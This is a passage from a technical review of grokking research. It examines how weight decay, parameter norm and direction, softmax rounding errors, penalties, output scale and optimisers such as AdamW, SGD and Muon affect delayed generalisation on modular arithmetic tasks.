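| Weight decay switched off | 0 of 3 | 10° |

The six failed runs had still not grokked after 30,000 steps, while the untouched networks grokked within about 4,000. In this set-up, weight decay therefore does something after memorisation that is essential for grokking, at least on anything like the normal timescale.

The two failing conditions, holding the norm constant and removing weight decay, are almost the same intervention in practice, although Truong and colleagues treat the first as blocking the shrinkage and the second as removing its cause. Weight decay multiplies every parameter by the same factor, and holding the norm constant multiplies them all by another common factor that undoes it, so the decay has no net effect. The main difference is that the norm can grow when weight decay is removed.

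Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm has to shrink. This cannot hold in general, because the Transformer in *Omnigrok* generalised without delay at a constant norm. But Liu and colleagues held the norm low from the start, whereas Truong and colleagues froze it at the high value it had reached by memorising. Both results fit the view that a network generalises poorly while its norm is too large, so the norm needs to shrink only in that case.

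The single rescaling by 0.9 is harder to reconcile with a norm threshold. It cuts $V$ by 19% at once, so by the law it should save about 420 steps. Instead, the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps faster to 419 steps slower. The predicted saving lies just outside this interval, but three pairs of runs are too few to settle the question.

### Why the direction has to change

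Multiplying all parameters by the same factor hardly changes such a network's answers. In a ReLU network with four weight matrices and no biases, halving every weight divides all 97 scores by 16, so the highest score remains the highest. A network that has only memorised its data therefore gives the same wrong answers at any norm, unless the direction of the parameter vector also changes.

Truong and colleagues turn this into a second condition. Let α be the angle between the current parameters and those at memorisation, so that the parameters have moved a distance $b = \sqrt{V}\sin\alpha$ sideways. If $G$ is the most that a unit of movement can change any score, the gap between two scores changes by at most $2Gb$. Wrong answers lead the right ones by some margin $M$, so correcting them requires $2Gb \ge M$. Since $V$ is no larger than $V_{\text{mem}}$ while the norm is falling, the angle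 has to satisfy

$$\sin\alpha \ge \frac{M}{2G\sqrt{V_{\text{mem}}}}.$$

They estimate $M$ at about 800, $G$ at 11 and $\sqrt{V_{\text{mem}}}$ at 109, and report that the formula gives 0.73, or 47°. That would match the angle at which test accuracy passed 50%. But 800 / (2 × 11 × 109) is 0.33, or 19°.

The condition seems to fit the results better when stated as a distance. It requires the networks to move sideways by 800/22, or about 36. The networks had moved about 36 when they reached 50% test accuracy, whereas those with a frozen norm had moved about 25 by the end of training. The agreement may be partly luck, because $G$ could be anywhere from 8 to 12.

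The theorem doesn't guarantee this result either. It assumes that the scores respond almost linearly to parameter changes, but the paper's worst-case estimate of the error from this assumption is 1,450, larger than the margin of 800. With an error that large, the theorem would place no limit on the angle.

Weight decay alone cannot change the direction of the parameter vector, because it shrinks every parameter by the same proportion. It probably changes the direction in combination with the gradient, which rebuilds only the weights that help to fit the training data, so weights that contribute little for their size fade relative to the rest. When Truong and colleagues froze the norm, they also stopped this process, so their experiment doesn't show whether the networks failed because of the norm of their parameters or because of the direction.

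The direction also settles more slowly than the norm. In the runs that grokked, the norm approached its final level with a time constant of about 1,200 steps, and the angle with one of about 4,800. The ratio of the two time constants stayed near 0.28 across 12 settings that varied η, λ, modulus, task and architecture. Because the time constants are nearly proportional, a formula that contains only the norm can predict the delay well even if the timing of generalisation depends on the direction.

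### When norm and generalisation come apart

Both papers include a proof that no grokking delay can occur unless the norm at memorisation exceeds the final norm. The March experiments contain an apparent exception. At λ = 2, three of ten runs grokked after about 44,000 steps, although the average squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 at the end. Truong and colleagues attribute the many failures at this setting to the lack of a gap between the two norms but don't explain the three successes. The norm may still have fallen in those three runs, since the reported figures are averages. If it didn't, something else produced the delayed generalisation.

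The norm also grew for a time in some runs of the two-layer Transformer without layer normalisation. Truong and colleagues followed 29 runs, all of which reached 95% test accuracy within about 4,200 steps while the norm was falling. In nine of them, $V$ kept falling to about 420, half the level at which the others settled, and then grew two- to fivefold. Test accuracy mostly stayed between 95% and 98% during this growth, and these runs took 3 to 18 times as long to reach 99% as to reach 95%. If grokking is defined by the usual 99% threshold rather than 95%, these nine networks grokked only after a period in which their norm rose.

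## Which ingredients can be removed without losing grokking?

Researchers have obtained grokking without weight decay, without an L2 penalty, without a falling training loss and without a neural network. One such case is enough to show that an ingredient isn't necessary, but the ingredient may still have a large effect on the delay when it is present. In several of these cases, another part of the set-up had much the same effect as the missing ingredient.

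### Weight decay under squared error

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with one hidden layer, no biases and an activation that squares its input. Training used full-batch gradient descent on the squared error, without momentum or regularisation. With about half of the modular arithmetic table as training data, the network fitted its training pairs and generalised much later. Its weight norms began to grow when it started to generalise.

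Gromov also worked out weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and squares the sum. With $A = 2\pi k a/p + \varphi$ and $B = 2\pi k b/p + \psi$, this gives

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B).$$

The last term is a wave in $a+b$. The output layer can align these terms so that they add up at the right answer, while the other terms have random phases and largely cancel. Gradient descent and AdamW both reached weights close to this solution.

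Networks can grok while their training loss stays nearly flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and with updates whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training pairs right and its loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. So grokking can't be explained entirely by Gromov's proposal that, once the training loss is low enough, the network can only lower it further by learning the right features.

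Gromov's network could grok without regularisation, but weight decay, momentum, dropout and AdamW generally shortened the time to grokking and reduced the amount of training data needed. Whether a network can grok without regularisation also depends on its architecture. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, report that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise under squared error without regularisation.

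### Weight decay under cross-entropy

Most grokking experiments use the cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Let $m$ be the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others, combined into a smooth maximum. The loss and its gradient with respect to the right answer's score $z$ are

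$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1.$$

In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds $1+e^{-m}$ to exactly 1 once $m$ exceeds about 16.6. It then computes the loss and this gradient as zero, although their true values are nonzero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse and argue that it explains why networks often fail to grok without weight decay.

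They trained an MLP with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the training set was large enough, the network began to generalise, then stopped improving once many training examples had collapsed. With 64-bit arithmetic, collapse came later and the network generalised further. With a small training set, collapse came before the network made any progress on unseen pairs. When they artificially set the right answers' gradients to zero in a network that was generalising, its progress stopped.

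The margins grow because, once the network gets its training pairs right, scaling up all its weights makes its predictions more confident and so lowers the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient soon points largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

They tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

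$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0,\\ 1/(1-x) & x < 0.\end{cases}$$

The other, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta.$$

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, later removed the rounding error without changing the loss. They computed the gradient as $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, which is mathematically equivalent to the usual form but doesn't become zero when the computer rounds the denominator to 1. None of the runs below used weight decay.

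| Network and task | Loss or gradient | Result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, $a+b$ modulo 113 | Standard | No progress |
| MLP, $a+b$ modulo 113 | StableMax | Grokked |
| MLP, $a+b$ modulo 113 | ⊥Grad with AdamW | Generalised with almost no delay |
| MLP, $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 | Standard | Rose to 61%, then fell to 23% |
| MLP, $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 | Rounding error removed | Rose to 85% |

The StableMax result shows that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is necessary, since the weight norm grew substantially while these networks generalised. It is weaker evidence that rounding was the only obstacle, because StableMax also changes the shape of the loss. If the right score is large and positive and the wrong ones are large and negative, doubling all of them cuts the StableMax loss to about a quarter. Under ordinary cross-entropy, doubling the margin from 10 to 20 cuts the loss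 by a factor of about 22,000. Gradients therefore stay much larger late in training with StableMax. Barron and colleagues' repair tests rounding on its own. With that repair, the network improved well beyond the point where the standard version broke down, but did not reach full accuracy.

Exact arithmetic wouldn't be enough under plain gradient descent either. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites Lyu and colleagues' estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take about $10^{100}$ steps. It would be this slow because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, which AdamW's rescaling compensates for. Prieto and colleagues saw the same pattern of progress and collapse with SGD when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient. Whether a network can grok without weight decay therefore depends on both the loss and the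 optimiser.

⊥Grad goes further than StableMax by removing most of the delay. A Transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 using SGD with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On addition, an MLP with ⊥Grad generalised faster than with the best weight decay that Prieto and colleagues tried. They conclude that the delay comes from the network inflating its scores. But a small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so SGD with ⊥Grad also keeps the norm near its starting value. The *Omnigrok* experiment had already removed most of the delay by fixing the norm at a low value. The ⊥Grad result is therefore consistent with either score inflation or the weight norm causing the delay.

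### Grokking through rounding errors

Rounding can also help a network grok without weight decay. Collapse sets the right answer's gradient to zero but leaves small gradients on the wrong answers. The running average of squared gradients that Adam and AdamW divide by shrinks towards zero. When an example's margin falls back below the threshold, its gradient suddenly returns, and the optimiser divides it by a tiny number and takes a huge step. These steps cause the "slingshot" spikes that Manir and Rupa blamed for the scatter in their Transformer's delays.

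Liu, Cao and colleagues removed the spikes by using 64-bit arithmetic for the loss alone. They also saw spikes in an MLP and a convolutional network, so attention isn't needed to produce them. AdamW is therefore a more likely source of the Transformer's scatter than attention, although Manir and Rupa's experiment can't confirm or rule this out.

On modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy. The original division run of 2022 had no weight decay either, so similar spikes may have helped it generalise. Barron and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the architecture. If the network has layer normalisation before its output and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the scores, so later steps are smaller relative to the weights, as if the learning rate had been cut. With neither layer normalisation nor weight decay, a spike caused the fall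 from 61% to 23% in the table.

AdamW's ϵ also matters. With weight decay, Barron and colleagues find that the margin settles near $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The default ϵ of $10^{-8}$ gives a margin of 18.4, which is above the rounding threshold of 16.6, while $10^{-7}$ gives 16.1, which is below it. In their Transformers trained on addition modulo 31, with λ = 1 and the default ϵ, removing the rounding error raised mean test accuracy from 94% to 100%.

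Training can also favour small weights without weight decay. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analyses gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest parameter, meant to imitate how Adam favours small weights without an explicit penalty.

### Other penalties, and depth in place of a penalty

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced the L2 penalty with either an L1 or a nuclear norm penalty. The L1 penalty is the sum of the parameters' absolute values and favours sparse solutions, in which most parameters are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values and favours low-rank matrices, which are built from a few simple patterns. An MLP trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with each penalty, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay before generalisation. Under the L1 penalty, the network generalised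 while its L2 norm increased.

After the model fits its data, a penalty of strength β provably takes a time proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate, to bring the penalised quantity close to its minimum. If that minimum corresponds to a solution that generalises, this time is the grokking delay. The delay scales with η and β in the same way under weight decay, but the size of the leftover weights matters more under an L1 penalty. L1 subtracts a fixed amount, ηβ, from a weight's magnitude at each step, so a leftover weight twice as large takes twice as long to disappear.

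The choice of penalty can determine whether a model generalises. Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an L1 penalty of 0.00001, the model fitted the measurements first and recovered the list much later. At this setting, the penalty takes about 100,000 steps to shrink a leftover weight of 0.1 to zero.

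Weight decay could not solve this problem at any strength. The 30 measurements leave 70 directions unconstrained, and for random measurements those directions contain about 70% of the true list's squared length, so weight decay removes most of the answer. When training started from large weights, the model's error still fell abruptly late in training, but it remained high. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

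L1 regularisation doesn't always lead to grokking either. According to Prieto and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking with L1 in Transformers. The suggested reason is that L1 pulls equally hard on large and small weights, so it may be too weak to stop large weights from growing.

Notsawo and colleagues also report that added depth can create or remove grokking without any explicit penalty. In their deep linear networks, gradient descent found sparse or low-rank solutions by itself, which it can't do with a single layer. A small example shows why. Suppose a model replaces a single coefficient $w$ with a product $uv$, which adds a layer but no new functions. For a given $w$, the smallest possible L2 penalty on $u$ and $v$ is

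$$\min_{uv=w}\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(u^2+v^2) = \lambda\,|w|.$$

This is an L1 penalty on $w$, so the extra layer makes weight decay favour sparse solutions, even though the weight decay in the code is unchanged.

With no penalty at all, the extra layer still changes how the model learns. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, gradient descent with small steps gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -2w\,\frac{dL}{dw}, \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{dL}{dw}$$

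for a single coefficient. With the same gradient, a coefficient of 0.001 now moves a thousand times more slowly than a coefficient of 1. Small coefficients therefore stay small while a few grow, and the model tends towards a sparse solution.

So whether architecture or regularisation produces grokking here is partly a matter of labelling. Adding a layer while holding λ fixed directly changes only the architecture, but it also changes which functions the training favours. Ranking the two factors, as Manir and Rupa do, assumes that they can be varied separately. The clearest evidence against that assumption comes from linear networks, and the size of the effect in a Transformer or a GELU network is uncertain.

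### Output scale and starting weights

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking without relying on weight decay. Training is "lazy" when a network fits its data while its features (the quantities its hidden layers compute) hardly change, and "rich" when it learns new features. On this account, the network first fits the training data lazily, using nearly random features, and generalises later, when it learns better ones.

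To control laziness, they multiply the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, a tiny change in the parameters changes the output enough to fit the data, so the features can stay almost as they were. But α also changes the size of the updates. As Singh and colleagues explain, the gradient of the squared error for the scaled output $\alpha f$ is

$$\alpha \sum_i \big(\alpha f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta},$$

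which grows roughly like α². Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by α², which keeps the updates comparable under SGD.

Singh and colleagues object that this correction is unnecessary under AdamW with cross-entropy, because a constant factor in the gradient cancels in AdamW's update. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore shrinks both the steps and the weight decay when α is above 1. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and α = 10, the decay time rises from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. The inverse law for weight decay would then predict much later grokking even if laziness had no effect. At a fixed learning rate, larger α sped up grokking. Singh and colleagues suggest that α mainly sets how sharply the softmax separates the scores in that case.

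They also found that the Transformer's features changed continuously throughout training, which they take as evidence against a switch from lazy to rich learning. This shows that the features weren't frozen, but the network could still have memorised mostly by using its early features. The objection also doesn't apply to the squared-error experiments under SGD, for which the correction was designed.

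Output scale alone isn't enough to cause grokking. Prieto and colleagues found that it controls the delay before generalisation in shallow networks trained with squared error, but these networks generalise at the normal scale anyway. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy and no regularisation, none of the scales they tried produced grokking.

They found a similar problem with large starting weights, which *Omnigrok* used to delay generalisation. They trained an MLP on handwritten digits with cross-entropy and starting weights 100 times their usual size. Without weight decay, nearly all the training examples collapsed and learning stopped. Weight decay shrank the weights, fewer examples collapsed and test accuracy improved. Rounding error therefore caused part of the apparent effect of the starting weights in this experiment.

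### The neural network itself

Grokking also occurs in models that aren't neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) found it in recursive feature machines trained on modular arithmetic, as Prieto and colleagues note. A recursive feature machine predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs. It then calculates which aspects of the input affect its predictions most, gives those more weight when measuring similarity, and fits the data again. It has no layers and doesn't learn by gradient descent. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that it groks at zero training loss, so a gradual fall in training loss can't be responsible. Miller and colleagues (2023) reported grokking in Gaussian processes, which also predict from similarities.

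Networks probably have to change their features to grok modular arithmetic. Gromov reports that infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed do not grok these tasks. On tasks that fixed features can solve, even linear models such as ridge regression can grok.

In the linear classifier of Vedantam and colleagues, a delay can arise without weight decay or changing features. The classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x + b$, and the ideal boundary between the two classes has $b = 0$. If one class has more training points close to the boundary, gradient descent pushes $b$ towards a non-zero value. The weights $w$ keep growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. The boundary's distance from its ideal position is $|b|/\lVert w\rVert$, so once $b$ has settled, halving this distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Vedantam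 and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on linear models. Levi and colleagues attribute the delay to comparing training loss with test accuracy, while Beck and colleagues found delays when the classes were only just separable.

In Gning and Dohmatob's solvable classifier, weight decay can even lengthen the delay. The model is $f(x) = uv\,x_1 + w\cdot z$, where $x_1$ is the label multiplied by the signal strength ε and $z$ contains only noise. Once the noise weights $w$ have adjusted, the contribution of the real feature, $\theta = \varepsilon uv$, follows approximately

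$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon q\,\theta\,(1-\beta-\theta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}.$$

For small λ, $q$ is about one minus the ratio of noise features to training examples. Growing from $\theta_0$ to a target $\delta$ takes

$$t = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon q\,(1-\beta)}\,\ln\frac{\delta\,(1-\beta-\theta_0)}{\theta_0\,(1-\beta-\delta)}.$$

Stronger weight decay raises β, which increases the time to reach the target accuracy. One of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments had 400 examples and 360 noise features, so $q$ is about 0.1, and θ had to reach 0.83 for 95% test accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.01, the formula gives a time of about 3,100 without weight decay and 3,900 with λ = 0.0001. If λ is above about 0.00017, the model never reaches 95% test accuracy.

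Increasing the weight decay λ lengthens the delay in this model because the slow part of training is growing a useful weight. In ridge regression, the slow part is removing useless weights, so increasing λ shortens the delay. Even so, both models have the same kind of training and test curves.

The number of noise features also affects whether and when the model generalises. If it is close to the number of training examples, the noise weights settle slowly and add to the delay. If it exceeds the number of training examples, the model can fit all the training labels using noise alone. Without weight decay, it then has no training signal left for learning the real feature and stays near chance on new data.

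Architecture could still have a substantial effect on the delay, even though many kinds of model grok. These models are slow to generalise for different reasons, so changing the architecture could change what makes generalisation slow and therefore the effect of weight decay.

The way a network's input is encoded can affect whether test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. In most of their experiments, Prieto and colleagues gave the MLP each number modulo 113 as a list of 113 entries, all zero except one. When they used a random 14-digit binary code instead, memorising the pairs became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation.

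## How much does the optimiser matter when the network is held fixed?

Other researchers have trained the same network with two optimisers, which Manir and Rupa never did. When these researchers tuned both optimisers at least roughly, replacing AdamW usually changed the time to grokking by less than a factor of two, whereas changing AdamW's learning rate changed it by a factor of eight. Most of them count steps from the start of training to 95% test accuracy, so their figures include the time the network takes to memorise the training data.

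### The comparison of 2022

Power and colleagues compared nine training set-ups for the same two-layer Transformer on the permutation task. They measured how well each one generalised within 100,000 steps when trained on different fractions of the data. Every set-up fitted the training data within 10,000 steps. Weight decay helped generalisation most, requiring less than half as much data as most of the other set-ups. Random noise also helped, whether it came from small batches or was added on purpose. The learning rate had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten.

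The experiment varied the noise, learning rate and weight decay within one family of optimisers, so it barely compares optimisers and gives no evidence about SGD. The text mentions full-batch gradient descent and SGD, but the appendix lists only AdamW and Adam, which is AdamW without the separate weight decay.

The finding about weight decay has held up well. Noise is unnecessary, since the networks of Gromov and of Manir and Rupa grokked on full batches. The range of learning rates that worked may have been narrow partly because training was limited to 100,000 steps. Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate twentyfold and 24 of their 25 Transformers grokked, but many of those at the lowest rate took more than 100,000 steps.

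Power and colleagues also tried weight decay that pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of zero. It helped, but less than decay towards zero. In ridge regression this kind of decay would be useless, because the weights in the unconstrained directions are already at their starting values. In a Transformer, memorisation can make the weights grow. Decay towards small starting values still shrinks them, which may be why it helped.

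### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, linked grokking to an instability of adaptive optimisers such as AdamW. They trained a two-layer Transformer on modular division, using Adam without weight decay. The model fitted its training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. In between, the output layer's weights repeatedly grew quickly until the training loss spiked, then levelled off while the network's features changed rapidly. They called these cycles slingshots and found that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of one.

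The cycles appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser, but not with SGD. Thilak and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simplified adaptive update for one parameter $x$ with gradient $g$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}.$$

Close to a minimum, $|g|$ is much smaller than ϵ, so the update amounts to gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ϵ. This rate is 100,000 when η = 0.001 and ϵ has its default value of $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent overshoots when its learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, so the update is guaranteed to settle only if the curvature is below 2ϵ/η, or 0.00002. At a sharper minimum, small gradients cause large steps that move the parameters away from it.

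A larger ϵ should therefore prevent slingshots. At ϵ = $10^{-5}$, the network had none and did not generalise within 500,000 steps. But a larger ϵ also slows late training. For a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$, raising ϵ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ makes the update about 90 times smaller, so the network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped changing.

Thilak and colleagues also found that slingshots are unnecessary. With weight decay, the same Transformer generalised about as well and much sooner, without a clear slingshot. Normalising the output layer's weights and inputs also gave stable training and similar generalisation. They suggest that preventing uncontrolled weight growth may matter most. Liu, Cao and colleagues have since traced the spikes to rounding errors in the loss. MLPs also grok under SGD, which produced no slingshots in these experiments. Slingshots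 are still a plausible trigger for grokking when an adaptive optimiser runs without weight decay.

### Can SGD grok?

In their March paper, Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking requires an optimiser that can memorise the data despite strong weight decay, which SGD cannot do. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 97 with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. The model grokked in all five AdamW runs, after 1,760 steps on average. It did not grok in any of the ten SGD runs, five with λ = 1 and five with λ = 2.

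None of the SGD runs fitted the training data. The squared norm of the parameters fell to about 0.0001 or less, leaving the weights close to zero. Because the networks never memorised the training data, these runs don't test whether SGD could have got from memorisation to generalisation.

The value λ = 1 suits AdamW but is far too large for SGD. In Truong and colleagues' May paper, a Transformer that had just memorised its data under AdamW had a gradient norm of about 0.05 and a parameter norm of about 109. With those norms, the pull towards zero under SGD with λ = 1 would be about 2,000 times as strong as the gradient. The two would balance at a λ of about 0.0005. This rough estimate is close to the values at which Manir and Rupa's MLPs grokked under SGD.

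The May paper describes the comparison as a "limited test" of one configuration and notes that momentum, longer training and a gradual increase in the learning rate remain untested. SGD had reached only 1.9% training accuracy after 20,000 steps.

The March paper also states that researchers have observed grokking only with adaptive methods, but fully connected networks grokked without them in experiments by Gromov and by Manir and Rupa. Manir and Rupa's claim that a Transformer needs AdamW to grok reliably may be true, but the runs at λ = 1 are not good evidence for it.

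### How Muon updates a weight matrix

Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon in 2024. Whereas AdamW rescales every parameter separately, Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. For a matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, it performs three operations:

$$B_t = \beta B_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t \approx UV^\top \;\text{ where }\; B_t = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\gamma\,O_t.$$

The first is ordinary momentum. In the second, orthogonalisation, Muon replaces all the matrix's singular values, the entries of Σ, with values close to 1. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $B$ has singular values of 10 and 0.1, the update moves the weights about equally far in both directions, although the gradient was a hundred times stronger in one. The update also doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so the steps stay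 large even when the gradient is tiny after memorisation.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ by Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides $B$ by its norm to get $X_0$ and then repeats

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k.$$

Each iteration turns a singular value σ into $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. In the usual implementation $a$ is about 3.4, so small singular values more than triple each time. The standard five iterations bring even a value of 0.003 close to 1, but a single iteration leaves it at about 0.01.

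The final operation multiplies the update by the learning rate and a factor $\gamma = \sqrt{\max(1,\, n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}})}$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the matrix's numbers of outputs and inputs, and then applies it. A layer with four times as many outputs as inputs has $\gamma = 2$. Researchers normally use Muon only for the hidden weight matrices and train the embeddings and the output layer with AdamW, so a "Muon" run uses two optimisers.

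Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on several arithmetic tasks and a parity task, using a Transformer and three versions of the softmax. On average, the network first reached 95% test accuracy after 102.89 passes through the data with Muon and 153.09 with AdamW, about 1.5 times as many. They report a t-statistic of 5.02 and a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸, but that t-statistic corresponds to a p-value of at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still very small.

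The design has larger problems. Tveit and colleagues gave both optimisers equivalent weight decay but did not report the learning rates or how they chose them, so one optimiser may have had better settings. They also trained on 80% of the table for addition and division. That much data usually leaves little grokking delay to shorten, so part of the measured gain may just be faster learning.

### Which part of Muon helps?

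Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, switched orthogonalisation and the factor γ on and off separately. Wang trained a one-layer Transformer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with η = 0.001, and recorded the step at which test accuracy first reached 95% and the step from which it stayed there until the end of training. The figures are means over five seeds.

| Optimiser for the hidden matrices | First reached 95% | Stayed above 95% from |
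|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1,856 ± 118 | 1,856 |
| Muon without γ | 1,744 ± 113 | 1,744 |
| Muon without orthogonalisation | 3,088 ± 1,107 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 ± 360 | 4,488 |

Removing γ made no significant difference (p = 0.21), which is unsurprising because γ only raises the learning rate of some matrices, for instance by a factor of two. Removing orthogonalisation made the network grok more slowly and much less consistently, and Wang concludes that the optimiser's benefit comes from orthogonalisation.

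The conclusion about orthogonalisation needs more care, because orthogonalisation changes the size of the update as well as its direction. It gives a 128 × 128 update a norm of about 11 however small the gradient is. Without it, the update shrinks with the gradient. To separate the two effects, Wang would have needed another variant that scaled the plain momentum update to the same norm as Muon's.

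Results at other learning rates suggest that update size accounts for much of the difference. In a repeat with four seeds at η = 0.001, the variant without orthogonalisation took about 1.8 times as long as full Muon. At η = 0.003 it took 938 steps, about 6% more than Muon's 881.

This variant also helps test whether SGD can train a Transformer to grok. Without orthogonalisation, Muon's update is SGD with momentum, apart from γ. Wang's Transformer therefore grokked with SGD on its hidden matrices, although AdamW still trained the embeddings and output layer and may have been mainly responsible for the grokking. At η = 0.0003, only one of four such runs grokked.

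The optimiser may also affect which solution the network learns. When the networks grokked, the largest singular value was about 5.5 under Muon and 15.9 under AdamW. AdamW concentrated the embeddings in a few frequencies, as in the circular solution of Nanda and colleagues, while Muon left them spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Random starting embeddings are also spread evenly, so Wang checked whether Muon had barely changed them. The embeddings had changed by about 99% of their original size under both optimisers, which Wang takes to rule this out. But weight decay alone could produce Muon's figure of 99.4% by shrinking the embeddings to 0.6% of their original size without changing their direction, and they would still be spread evenly. Measuring the angle between the starting and final embeddings would distinguish the two explanations.

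### Reaching the threshold and staying above it

Wang repeated the comparison at three learning rates, with four seeds at each rate. Each cell gives the step at which test accuracy first reached 95%, followed by the step from which it stayed there.

| Optimiser | η = 0.0003 | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,750 (3 of 4 runs); 7,633 | 2,381; 6,044 | 838; 7,769 |
| Muon | 5,481; 5,481 | 1,856; 4,744 | 881; 6,631 |
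| Muon without γ | 5,925; 5,925 | 1,738; 4,550 | 731; 7,019 |
| The same, with one iteration | 4,875; 4,875 | 1,512; 5,438 | 662; 7,600 |

All four optimisers reach 95% accuracy fastest at η = 0.003, where AdamW is slightly ahead of full Muon. If accuracy has to stay above 95%, that learning rate is a poor choice, and full Muon is ahead of AdamW at all three rates. The one-iteration variant of Muon is the first to reach 95% at every rate, but at η = 0.001 it takes longer than full Muon to stay above that level. In a separate comparison with eight seeds, the variant's accuracy collapsed after grokking in six runs, to as low as 23%.

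But a sustained time means little unless the length of training is known, because extra training can only move the last dip later. In Wang's first table, Muon stayed above 95% from step 1,856, but in the sweep, at the same learning rate, it did so only from step 4,744. The first crossings agree, so at least one run in the sweep must have dipped later, probably because those runs lasted longer.

The choice of task can also reverse the ranking. On subtraction, AdamW first reached 95% after 5,850 steps in all five runs, while Muon took 8,925 in the four runs that succeeded. Wang attributes this to γ and writes that both variants without it beat AdamW, but only the one-iteration variant did, with 5,040 steps. The five-iteration variant took 6,230. Muon was faster than AdamW on multiplication, but that task is nearly the same as addition for these networks. Full Muon's advantage did not carry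 over to subtraction, the only substantially different task in the study.

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, followed training for much longer and found Muon less stable than AdamW. They trained a one-layer Transformer without normalisation on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, for up to 100,000 steps. All nine Muon settings they tried grokked and later fell below 95% test accuracy. In five Muon runs at the chosen setting, accuracy was below 95% in 137 to 321 of roughly 950 later evaluations. The AdamW runs had at most two such evaluations each. However, AdamW was less stable at higher learning rates, and four of its seven successful settings also collapsed.

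The damage in five failures came from the output layer, which AdamW was training. For each failure, Janati and colleagues compared the network just before and just after one update. The old output layer still gave mostly correct answers with the new features, but the new output layer did much worse even with the old features. Replacement output layers fitted only to training examples reached at least 98% test accuracy on the collapsed networks, so the networks had kept most of what they had learned.

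Rounding errors in the cross-entropy loss played a large part in the collapse. When Janati and colleagues computed the loss more accurately from step 6,000, none of five runs collapsed before step 100,000. Cutting Muon's learning rate tenfold did not prevent collapse in any of the five. Muon's hidden matrices still mattered, because freezing either them or the output layer prevented collapse in a 2,000-step test.

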